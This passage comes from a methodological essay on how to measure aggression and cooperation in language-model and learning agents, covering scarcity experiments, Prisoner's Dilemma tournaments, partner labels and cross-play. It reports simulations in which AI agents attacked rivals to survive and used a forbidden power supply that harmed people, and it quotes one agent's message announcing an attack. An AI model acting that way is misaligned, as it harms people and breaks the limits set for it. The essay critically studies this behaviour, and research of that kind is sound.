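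The evidence for a difference between models is stronger. GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and the two Claude models in none of twelve, which gives a p-value of about 0.0007, although nobody chose that comparison in advance. Zero attacks in six trials is still only a rough estimate of a model's attack rate. A model that attacks in 30% of such trials would show no attacks in six trials about 12% of the time.

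Even if the "game" effect is real, the result doesn't establish why GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the model's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, but the word "game" could also have suggested fair play or made dying seem less serious. It could just as easily have encouraged attacks, since killing rivals is normal in many games. The models also did not all respond alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence.

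*Survival Games* (2025) varied the framing more directly. It placed a robot controlled by a language model with two simulated humans who were short of food, and compared a prompt about keeping everyone alive with one about the robot's own survival. It ran each model three times with each prompt. Even if a model stole in all three runs with one prompt and in none with the other, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.10.

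### The missing comparison with plenty

The two-agent trials also lack a condition with abundant food, so we know how often GPT-4o attacked when there was nothing to eat, but not how often the same pair would have attacked when food was plentiful. In Kelley's terms, the trials provide consensus information but no distinctiveness information.

Masumori and Ikegami also ran a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked. These models can therefore become violent even when there is some food. But the simulation also differed from the two-agent trials in its length, the number of agents and their energy, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of scarcity.

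A proper control would start the same two agents side by side with 20 units each and put food next to them. Another version could give each agent 200 units and no food, which would separate the effect of being hungry now from the effect of expecting no food later. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of overuse by groups of language-model agents, makes this kind of comparison by using abundance as a negative control, a condition in which the effect under study should not appear.

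The result of such a control is hard to predict. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated society of language-model agents, the aggression score was highest when food was abundant (0.093). Agents there also often shared energy, and moderate scarcity seemed to encourage coordination.

Experimenters can also reduce the role of wording by changing a number in the simulator and keeping the instructions the same. The world in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) suits this method because it has eight places where food grows back by a set amount each turn, and the prompt gives no advice on strategy or cooperation. If experimenters lowered that amount, an agent would discover the shortage by running low on food, not by reading about it in the prompt.

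### Six levels of sugar

Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, varied scarcity in a version of Sugarscape by using six average densities, from 0.5 to 3 units of sugar per square. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini. Each of the 135 runs began with 50 agents and lasted up to 200 steps. An agent could attack another on an adjacent square. The agent with more sugar almost always won and took everything the other had, and the loser died.

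The researchers also tried to give the agents a disposition. Each agent had a "gene", a number between −1 and 1 that its offspring inherited with small changes. According to the prompt, a greater difference between two agents' genes made them more inclined to attack each other.

As sugar became more plentiful, attacks fell from 4–5% of decisions to 2–3%. This fits the idea that scarcity causes aggression, and because the agents' weights were fixed, their different worlds had not shaped them beforehand. However, sugar also changed which agents were alive. Populations shrank faster in the scarce worlds, so young agents probably made a larger share of the decisions there. Young agents attacked in 5–6% of decisions and those older than 75 steps in about 2%. Differences in age could therefore explain some of the fall, and comparing agents of the same age would show whether they do.

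### What counts as an opportunity

An attack rate per opportunity depends on what the researcher counts as an opportunity. Moroni and colleagues published enough figures to calculate it in three ways:

| Attacks | Opportunities | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6,153 | 91,991 decisions with another agent in view | 6.7% |
| 3,801 | 49,790 decisions with an agent on an adjacent square | 7.6% |
| 4,521 | 376,419 cases of one agent being next to another | 1.2% |

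The 376,419 cases include every agent at every step, and an agent with three neighbours counts as three cases. While an agent was travelling to a distant square, the program did not call the model for a new decision until the agent arrived, so the agent could pass a neighbour without the model having a chance to choose an attack. An agent has at most four adjacent squares, so the 49,790 decisions can account for at most 199,160 cases. If both counts cover the same runs, at least 177,000 cases, nearly half, arose at steps when the program did not call the model for a decision.

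The second row is the best of the three for a claim about the model's disposition, because it counts only moments when the model had a choice and somebody to attack. The third row is closer to the risk an agent faces from its neighbours, but it would be a poor basis for comparing scarce and abundant worlds. If agents have to travel further when sugar is scarce, the model makes fewer decisions per step, and the rate in the third row falls even if the model is just as willing to attack.

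The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Agents could not see how much sugar their neighbours had, yet they attacked in 1.41% of cases where a fully informed agent would have gained by attacking and in 1.03% of the others. Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents somehow estimated their neighbours' strength. But agents that had survived a long time tended to be rich and to stay still, so the model decided for them at almost every step. Poorer agents travelled more and had fewer chances to attack. Rich agents could therefore attack at a higher rate per case without estimating their neighbours' strength.

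Rates per trial also need converting to rates per decision. In the trials by Masumori and Ikegami, 20 units of energy last an agent about 20 steps at most, so a pair makes up to 40 decisions. If the chance of an attack were the same at each decision, a 4.4% chance would produce an attack in 83.3% of trials. If the pair kept moving and made only 20 decisions, the chance would have to be 8.6%. The difference between GPT-4o's 83.3% and the 7.6% that GPT-4o-mini reached in the sugar experiment is therefore much smaller than it appears.

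This matters because Moroni and colleagues describe their low attack rates as consistent with GPT-4o-mini's 0% in the two-agent trials. An agent that attacks in 7.6% of decisions would attack at least once in 79% of 20-decision trials, so six trials without an attack would be extremely unlikely. The sentence linking genes to aggression may have made the agents more violent in general, but every agent received it, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without it. The studies may also have used different models, since the version name that Masumori and Ikegami list for GPT-4o-mini contains the release date of another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

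### Why variance explained understates effects on rare acts

Moroni and colleagues conclude that the gene instruction had a negligible effect, because genetic difference explained less than 0.1% of the variance in whether agents attacked. The correlation was 0.024, which squares to about 0.06%. But variance explained is a misleading measure of an effect on a rare act.

Suppose agents attack similar neighbours in 2% of decisions and dissimilar ones in 4%, and meet each kind equally often. The instruction has then doubled the attack rate. Overall, agents attack 3% of the time, so the variance of the outcome is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Each group's rate is one percentage point from the average, so the variance between the groups is 0.01² = 0.0001, or 0.34% of the total. The share is this small because even agents facing dissimilar neighbours usually do something other than attack.

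It is better to compare the rates. Combining the cells of the study's published grid shows that agents attacked in 6.7% of decisions when their average genetic difference from the agents in view was below 0.3, and in 8.9% when it was 1.2 or more, an increase of about a third. Among agents with at least six others in view, the rate roughly doubled, from 6.0% to 12.3%, though the second figure comes from only 219 decisions.

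Still, these differences do not establish that the agents followed the instruction. When Moroni and colleagues looked at individual pairs, agents with genes near −1 or 1 were involved in the most attacks, including attacks on agents almost identical to themselves. Pairs in which both genes were near −0.75 had an attack rate of 2.8% per case, higher than the 1.9–2.5% for pairs at opposite extremes. An agent with an extreme gene tends to differ more from the agents around it, so the apparent effect of difference may partly be an effect of extreme gene values, which the prompt never linked to aggression.

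### Models that respond to scarcity and models that do not

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested 11 models at three levels of scarcity in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Each run has four agents, all copies of one model, and each agent needs 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. Agents can draw from a shared battery, which does not refill. They can also take 10 units at a time from a city power grid, but they are warned in the prompt that this is forbidden and harms people by cutting power to homes and hospitals.

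Each agent starts with 30 units in the high-resource world, 15 in the medium world and 10 in the low world. In each world, the battery holds that same number of units. Only the agents in the low world need extra power, and their battery holds exactly enough for all four to survive if they share it equally. The table gives the four agents' combined uses of the forbidden supply, averaged over ten runs.

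| Model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Scarcity significantly changed the behavior of five of the 11 models. Its effect depended on the model, which is an interaction effect. Going from plenty to shortage added 11.6 uses for Qwen and almost nothing for Llama. The model mattered more than the level of scarcity, with averages in the low world alone ranging from 0.1 to 36.0 across models.

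For Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the increase came between the high and medium worlds, although agents in the medium world already had enough power to survive. In a published log, one of its agents wrote in turn 5, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low", when it needed at most 9. The model was responding to a shortage it had misjudged. Comparing only worlds where agents need more power with worlds where they don't would miss this.

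The forbidden supply is unlimited, so an agent that uses it harms people outside the simulation but takes nothing from the other agents. The agents compete with each other for the battery. The published totals imply that agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the well-behaved models, emptied the battery in all three worlds, even when they started with more than twice the power they needed. In the low world, only 45% of them survived, because some took more than an equal share and left too little for the rest. Poor planning could explain this as well as rivalry could. Either way, a model's refusal to harm people outside the group is weak evidence about how it treats competitors within it.

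The effect of scarcity on a model can also depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. In this experiment, the prompt made survival the agent's primary goal, and a warning of a "personal crisis" appeared whenever its power fell below 5, which happens sooner in a scarce world. Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a short addition to the prompt telling agents that they felt guilty after using the forbidden supply and satisfied after sharing power. In the low world, this addition cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's uses of the forbidden supply from 36.0 to 8.5, a bigger change than any produced by scarcity. For Qwen, it almost eliminated forbidden use in the high world (1.8) but left it at 20.8 in the low one.

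### What fixed weights rule out and what they leave open

These agents' weights did not change during the experiment, so they could not have developed a habit of attacking through repeated reward, the way the Gathering players did. They could still adapt within a run, because Masumori and Ikegami's agents kept notes for three steps and Moroni and colleagues' prompt listed recent events, including the results of fights. Comparing only the first decision in each run would exclude this adaptation.

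A link between scarcity and bad conduct also does not reveal the mechanism. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied trading agents and found that those with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending misaligned messages. When two other judge models labeled the messages, the estimate fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and neither was clearly different from no effect. Low stock arose during the runs and was not assigned by the experimenters. Agents may have misled others to obtain goods, or they may have stopped checking their facts under pressure.

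Role-play is another possible explanation. Before attacking, one agent in the two-agent trials sent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami interpret such messages as evidence of a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. A model might instead write the same line because it is continuing a familiar story about two survivors with too little food. In that case, its behaviour might not carry over to a shortage of computing time or money in a real task.

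A model may also recognise the simulation. Sugarscape was published in 1996, and a model trained on text about it could reproduce what its agents usually do. An experimenter could check by keeping the rules and quantities but changing the story, for example by making the agents delivery robots that share chargers and can disable one another. If scarcity raised attacks by a similar amount in both versions, recognition of Sugarscape would be a less likely explanation. The experiment would need to test each story at each level of scarcity, with many more than six trials per combination.

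## Swapping the co-player while the focal agent stays the same

In the scarcity experiments with language models, an agent and its neighbours usually ran on the same model. A high attack rate in such a group could mean that the model often starts fights, or that it rarely starts them but retaliates whenever it is attacked. An experimenter can find out which by replacing the neighbours while keeping the focal agent and the task the same.

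The simplest replacement is a scripted player, a short program that follows a fixed rule. Common rules are to always cooperate, to always defect, or to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The replacement can also be a trained agent that the focal agent has never met. Because the focal agent's weights stay frozen, a consistent difference in how it treats two partners must come from the partners.

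This experiment is easy to confuse with two others. In one, the experimenter changes only the partner's label, for instance by calling the same program a human, an AI or a copy of the focal agent. The partner's behaviour and the focal agent's weights stay the same. In the other, the experimenter changes which partners the focal agent meets during training. This produces a different agent, so the experiment is about where a disposition comes from.

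### Starting a fight and answering one

An unconditional cooperator never defects, so an agent that defects against it cannot be retaliating. The agent may be exploiting its partner for gain, or it may be afraid, since it doesn't know at the start that the partner will never defect. The timing of its defections helps distinguish these motives. Defecting at once and then relenting as the partner keeps cooperating suggests fear, while cooperating at first and then defecting round after round suggests exploitation.

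Researchers can also use scripted co-players to separate greed from fear without changing the payoffs. Greed is the only reason to attack a co-player that always cooperates, and fear is the only reason to attack one that always defects.

| Scripted partner | What a defection by the focal agent can mean |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Exploitation, or fear that turns out to be mistaken |
| Always defects | Self-defence, except in the opening round |
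| Defects once, then cooperates | Retaliation soon afterwards; a grudge or exploitation many rounds later |
| Tit-for-tat | The focal agent started the conflict, though its later defections may be part of a feud |

### Ten rounds against a fixed script

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against one another and against three scripted players. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 10 points and the other player earned none. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show clearly why testing a model against one partner is not enough. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each model defected.

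| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude 2 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| text-davinci-003 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 looks as peaceful as Llama 2 against the cooperator but more aggressive than Claude 2 against the defector. It never defected first, but it never returned to cooperation after its partner defected, even once. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 did nearly the reverse, defecting most against the cooperator.

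The scores give some evidence of when the models defected. Claude 2 earned 88 points against the partner that defected once, which fits a cooperative opening (0 points), eight later defections (80) and one more round of cooperation (8). It would have earned 91 if it had opened by defecting. The score of text-davinci-003 also fits only a cooperative opening. The first prompt is the same for every partner, so both models probably opened by cooperating with the unconditional cooperator too, then defected for the remaining nine rounds, which looks like exploitation. However, the figures fit a single game per pairing, so they are weak evidence of how often each model would repeat this.

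GPT-4's refusal to forgive is harder to interpret because it also earned the most points available after the first round. The players knew the game would last ten rounds, and standard theory recommends defecting throughout such a game. To check whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner was cooperating again, Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. It still defected in all ten rounds. It also mostly refused to forgive when they renamed the options, changed the currency or used two different cover stories. But it began to cooperate again when they added a sentence saying that other players sometimes make mistakes.

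The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games against partners that defected at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 readily forgave partners that rarely defected. Llama 3 was exploitative unless its partner always cooperated, so a test with only an unconditional cooperator would have missed this behavior.

A known final round can also reveal exploitation, because nobody can retaliate after it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, 38 games and 826,990 decisions, with both fixed strategies and other models as partners. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it distinguishes models that defect unconditionally, models that cooperate to the end, and models that cooperate until a late defection. The last two kinds would look almost identical in an average over all ten rounds.

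### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and collected 31,949 decisions from language models. Most tournaments started with two copies each of two models and ten scripted strategies, and every player met every other. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and weak ones lost them. In each round, both players scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player scored 0. The models knew only the chance that a match would end after any round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%.

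To describe a model's style, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often it cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. They call the resulting four numbers a strategic fingerprint. Here are the percentages for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Previous round | GPT-4o-mini, 10% chance of ending | Gemini, 10% | GPT-4o-mini, 25% | Gemini, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.1 |
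| Only the partner defected | 15.5 | 3.4 | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| Only the model defected | 33.3 | 20.2 | 55.9 | 12.8 |
| Both defected | 8.9 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 12.2 |

The top row is the most useful for separating initiation from retaliation, because a defection after mutual cooperation has no immediate provocation. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless and Machiavellian, but when the match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it broke off mutual cooperation in 0.8% of cases, the same rate as GPT-4o-mini. The models differed mainly in what they did after a defection. Gemini almost never went back to cooperating after a partner had exploited it, and it was more likely to keep defecting after it had exploited a partner.

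Fingerprints leave out opening moves, which matter most when matches are short. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all decisions are opening moves. In the tournament with that setting, Gemini cooperated 2.2% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 95.7%. The partner's behaviour cannot explain such a large gap, because a model making its opening move has no information about its partner. The prompts were also identical, although the sampling settings may have differed slightly.

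A short calculation shows that Gemini's change of behaviour fits the payoffs. Suppose the partner is Grim Trigger, a script that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Let δ be the chance that the match continues after each round. If we ignore the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, a player can expect

3 / (1 − δ) points from always cooperating, and

5 + δ / (1 − δ) points from always defecting.

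Cooperation earns more whenever the chance of the game ending after each round is below 50% (δ above one half). It earns 30 points against 14 for defection when that chance is 10%, and 12 against 8 when it is 25%. At 75%, defection earns more, by 5.3 points to 4. Gemini switched to defection where a player interested only in points would. GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating even at 75%, so this pressure did not create a strong situation.

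Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and none of their scripts always cooperated or always defected. The mix of partners also changed as strategies gained copies. By the fourth phase of the tournament with the shortest matches, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini.

A model's fingerprint depends on its mix of partners. In another tournament with a 10% chance that a match would end after each round, the players were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini, Claude 3 Haiku and two scripts. GPT-4o-mini cooperated after being exploited in 47.3% of cases, three times its earlier rate. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that models become more cooperative around other capable agents. But the models kept no memory between matches and received no description of the other players, so they could judge a partner only from the current match. A simpler explanation is that the earlier rounds of those matches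 were different. A defection is easier to forgive from a partner that has cooperated ten times than from one that has defected often, but the fingerprint counts both cases the same way.

### When the partner responds

Gemini's matches against Grim Trigger show the main weakness of swapping partners. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 70.1% of its moves against this script, compared with 85.2% against all partners. Grim Trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have started every conflict between them. But the cooperation rate doesn't measure how often Gemini started conflicts, because later defections in the same conflict also lower it. A player that first defects in round 4 of a ten-round match and then keeps defecting has defected seven times but started only one conflict.

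After the opening move, the focal agent's situation is therefore partly of its own making. An agent that defects early soon faces a partner that defects back, and its later defections look like self-defence. With a more forgiving partner, the same agent would have met more cooperation. Conditional rates like those in a fingerprint help to separate the agent's disposition from its situation, but they can miss the defection that started the conflict. If Gemini had broken off cooperation with Grim Trigger only at its usual rate of 0.8% per round, and had defected ever after, about 7% of its moves would have been defections, but the actual figure was 30%. Opening defections may account for much of the gap, though there were only 20 matches.

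One remedy is a script that ignores the focal agent's moves, such as a partner that defects at random in a fixed share of rounds. Every agent then faces the same provocations on average. But this removes reciprocity. Neither cooperation nor retaliation can influence the partner, so a player interested only in points should always defect. Gemini reached this conclusion against a script that alternated between cooperating and defecting, and its explanation gave the correct reason. Defection under these conditions may therefore reflect good reasoning more than hostility.

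Changing the partner every round also limits feedback, because an agent that suffers a defection does not play the defector in the next round. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with shuffled ones. The open-source models did not change their behaviour between the two settings the way people did. One of them, Phi, cooperated about as often as people with a fixed partner but behaved very differently from them when partners changed. With shuffled partners, researchers cannot watch a feud or a reconciliation develop between two agents.

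A researcher can control the history of a match completely by writing it. The researcher puts a record of, say, six rounds in the prompt and samples the model's next move several hundred times. Changing one recorded move and sampling again then measures the effect of that move. Language models suit this method because all they know of a match is text. Akata and colleagues did something similar in a coordination game, but they asked GPT-4 to predict moves in a recorded match between two other players, not to choose its own. GPT-4 correctly predicted an alternating player's moves from round 3 onwards as an observer, compared with round 5 when it was playing.

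Replays also have drawbacks. The history includes moves that the focal agent might never have made, and a model that reads that it has defected five times may keep defecting for consistency. A replay also doesn't show how often the agent would reach that position on its own. Researchers who analyse only opening moves avoid both problems, since there is no history yet, but they learn nothing about retaliation or forgiveness. Opening moves are most useful for studying what an agent believes about its partner before play begins.

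### Changing only the partner's label

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) changed what models read about their partner in a 20-round public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally between the two players. Each contributed point therefore returned only 0.8 points to its contributor, but both players did better when both contributed everything (16 points each per round) than when neither contributed anything (10 each).

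GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3. The prompt either described the partner as another AI agent or falsely gave it the model's own name. Long and Teplica also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, to maximise its own payoff, or neither. For players with the same instruction, the table shows how the average contribution, in points per round, changed when the partner had the model's own name. The second study used different wording, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

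| Model | Collective, first study | Collective, second study | Selfish, first study | Selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |

In the first study, the label made models given the collective instruction less generous and models given the selfish instruction more generous. With no instruction, it changed average contributions by about half a point or less. Because the direction of the effect depended on the instruction, we can't call it a preference for one's own kind.

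These averages include feedback between the players, because both received the new label at once. If the label made GPT-4o give less, Claude Sonnet 4 might then have given less in return. The first round has no such feedback, and Long and Teplica found gaps of two to three points in that round for every model except Llama 4. This is good evidence that the label mattered before the partner had acted.

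The second study is weaker support than Long and Teplica suggest. Most of its effects were far smaller than those in the first study, and some changed direction, though they describe the effects as slightly less pronounced. The reason is unclear because the prompt changed in several ways between the studies. The reminders of the rules and the partner's name may have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated them in the first study as a hint to reconsider its strategy.

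A label can also change what an agent expects its partner to do, which makes it hard to separate attitude from prediction. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which models were told how similar their partner was to them. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, models switched to full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%, although the effect varied greatly between models. A model might favour similar agents, or it might reason that a similar agent will probably make the same choice. With *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, a player using the second kind of reasoning should cooperate if it thinks a matching choice is more than two-thirds likely. This calculation does not explain why some models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

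Neither study described the partner as human. *When Trust Collides* (2025) provides a suitable template, though its focal players were people. Each person played three 50-round games against language-model agents, labelled as a human in one game, a rule-based AI in another and a language model in the third. To adapt this design for a focal language model, researchers could have the co-player follow the same fixed script under all three labels, then compare the focal model's opening moves and its responses to an identical defection.

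### Partners met in training

Changing an agent's training partners can change how it later treats strangers. Researchers test this by freezing the trained agent and pairing it with held-out co-players, agents that took no part in its training. *Melting Pot 2.0*, a 2022 collection of test games, includes such co-players. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues used them to test agents in grid-world versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

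The held-out partners included a cooperator, a defector, a tit-for-tat player and two players that stopped cooperating for good after one or two defections. Another cooperated three times and then always defected. Yet another began by defecting and switched to tit-for-tat only if the focal agent defected too. An agent that never retaliates would keep losing to that partner, so the test can reveal a failure to retaliate as well as a readiness to defect first.

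Madhushani and colleagues trained the focal agent with partners that placed different weights on other players' rewards. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, it learned to adjust its behaviour to its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned one policy for all partners and did poorly with unfamiliar ones. When an agent treats every partner the same way, it makes little sense to describe its defections as retaliation. The standard test measures reward, which can mislead a researcher studying aggression because an agent can score well by exploiting a cooperator.

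Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that training partners determined whether agents learned to cooperate. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of a match, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against simple scripted players. Five random probabilities defined each script: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The learners were not told which kind of partner they had and had to work it out from its moves. They ended up cooperating with each other.

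Weis and colleagues then tested two changes separately. In one version, learners played only against other learners. In the other, they still faced the mixed pool, but at the start of each match they received either the script's probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. Both versions ended in mutual defection. The game and its payoffs were the same throughout, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the defection. However, the version without scripts also removed some early training on matches between scripted players, so the change of partner may not be the only cause of its result.

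Under the proposed mechanism, learners that have to identify their partner become good at adapting to it within a match, which makes them vulnerable to extortion. A partner can behave so that the learner's best response is to cooperate, even though the partner takes the larger share. Weis and colleagues tested this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

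Learners that come to cooperate in this way may not cooperate with unfamiliar co-players that pose no threat. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, and the mixed pool rewards learners for finding best responses to scripts. A learner that cooperates reliably with other learners might therefore exploit an always-cooperate script, and observing it only with its training partners would not reveal this.

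## Cross-play between training populations

Experiments with a scripted co-player test how an agent treats one kind of partner, designed by the experimenter. In practice, an agent will often meet other trained agents, which learned their habits with different partners and in different conditions. *Cross-play* tests this case by pairing agents that trained separately, while *self-play* pairs an agent with a copy of itself or with its training partner.

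A *training population* is a set of agents trained under the same conditions, usually with one another. In a full cross-play experiment, the experimenter trains several populations, for example some with few apples and some with many, and then freezes the agents' weights. An agent from each population plays an agent from every population, including its own, in the same world. In each match, the experimenter records each agent's attack rate per opportunity. The results form a matrix with a row for each attacker's population and a column for each target's. A match between two populations fills two cells, because either agent may attack the other.

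If the diagonal cells, where a population meets itself, pair training partners while all the other cells pair strangers, familiarity could explain any difference between the diagonal and the rest. It is safer to train at least two populations under each condition and fill the diagonal with matches between those populations. The experimenter can then test for the effect of familiarity separately by comparing these matches with matches between training partners.

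### Actor, partner and pair effects

Psychologists get a similar matrix when they record how each member of a group behaves towards every other member. The social relations model, which David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie set out in 1984, splits such behaviour into components. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), a study of debates between language-model agents, cites this model as a reason to treat an agent's messages as a product of its partner as well as its assigned role. Applied to attacks, the model is

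attack rate of *i* against *j* = mean + actor effect of *i* + partner effect of *j* + pair effect of *i* with *j*.

The actor effect is how much more often population *i* attacks than the average population does, whoever it meets. It is the closest of these terms to a disposition. The partner effect is how much more often other agents attack population *j* than they attack the average population. The pair effect is whatever remains, such as a particular hostility between two populations.

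Here is an invented case with two populations:

| Attacker | Against scarcity-trained | Against abundance-trained | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity-trained | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Abundance-trained | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Column average | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |

The overall mean attack rate is 37.5%. Scarcity-trained agents attack 55% of the time on average, so their actor effect is +17.5 points, and abundance-trained agents have an actor effect of −17.5. Agents attack scarcity-trained targets 45% of the time and abundance-trained targets 30%, which gives partner effects of +7.5 and −7.5. Adding these effects to the mean, we would expect scarcity-trained agents to attack each other 37.5 + 17.5 + 7.5 = 62.5% of the time. The actual rate is 60%, so the pair effect is −2.5. The pair effect is also −2.5 when abundance-trained agents meet each other, and +2.5 in the two mixed cells.

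Of the 50-point difference between the populations in self-play (60% versus 10%), 35 points come from the attackers. The other 15 come from the targets, because scarcity-trained agents also face partners that draw more attacks. Self-play alone can't separate these two effects, so the beam-use rates in Gathering have this problem, since they came from pairs that trained together.

A partner effect has several possible explanations. Scarcity-trained agents may draw attacks because they shoot first and their partners shoot back, or because they crowd around the apples and get in the way. Counting only the first attack in each match would exclude retaliation from the count. If the partner effect then disappeared, retaliation would be the likely cause.

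The pair effects in this example are small but easy to interpret. Meeting a scarcity-trained partner instead of an abundance-trained one raises the attack rate of scarcity-trained agents by 10 percentage points and that of abundance-trained agents by 20. For the 10-point difference between these increases to be twice its standard error, each cell would need about 320 independent opportunities to attack. Attacks within a match are not independent, and agents from one training run tend to be alike, so an experimenter would need many matches and several separately trained populations.

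### When a clash of conventions looks like hostility

The term "cross-play" comes from research on cooperation, where agents have no reason to attack each other. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied Hanabi, a card game in which two players share a score of up to 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not its own, and the two can exchange a limited set of hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of several methods, varying the random seed and network design, then paired each agent with every other agent trained by the same method. With the standard method, agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with the others.

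These agents were skilful and had the same goal, but they had learned incompatible conventions. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card". Its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card", which risked a wrong play, and three wrong plays end the game.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11, so they would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that stands out. The researchers' training method, other-play, teaches agents to do this by randomly relabelling equivalent parts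 of the game, such as the card colours in Hanabi. It raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged.

In a study of conflict, researchers could easily mistake clashing conventions for hostility. Suppose that in one population the first player always keeps to the left half of the map and the second to the right, while in another population the sides are reversed. When agents from the two populations meet, both may head for the same half, compete for the same apples and collect fewer than usual. A researcher who saw only the low scores might conclude that the agents had fought.

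Counting attacks is better than looking at scores, but it doesn't remove the problem completely. If agents in both populations also fire at anyone who enters their half, they will rarely fire at their training partners and often at strangers. The matrix might look like this:

| Attacker | Against left-first | Against right-first |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 5% | 45% |
| Right-first | 45% | 5% |

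Every row and column averages 25%, so the actor and partner effects are all zero, and the pair effects are plus or minus 20 points. Neither population is more aggressive than the other, although each looks violent when it plays against the other.

A tendency to attack outsiders would produce the same matrix as a clash of conventions. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by borrowing the idea behind other-play and reversing left and right in both what one population's agents see and how they move. Their conventions would then match the other population's. If the attacks stopped, the clash of conventions caused them. If agents still attacked strangers at the same rate, a tendency to attack outsiders would be more likely.

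### Whether a new random seed makes a new partner

Training many populations takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run the same code several times with different random seeds and treat agents from different runs as unfamiliar to one another. This works only if the seeds produce agents that differ enough.

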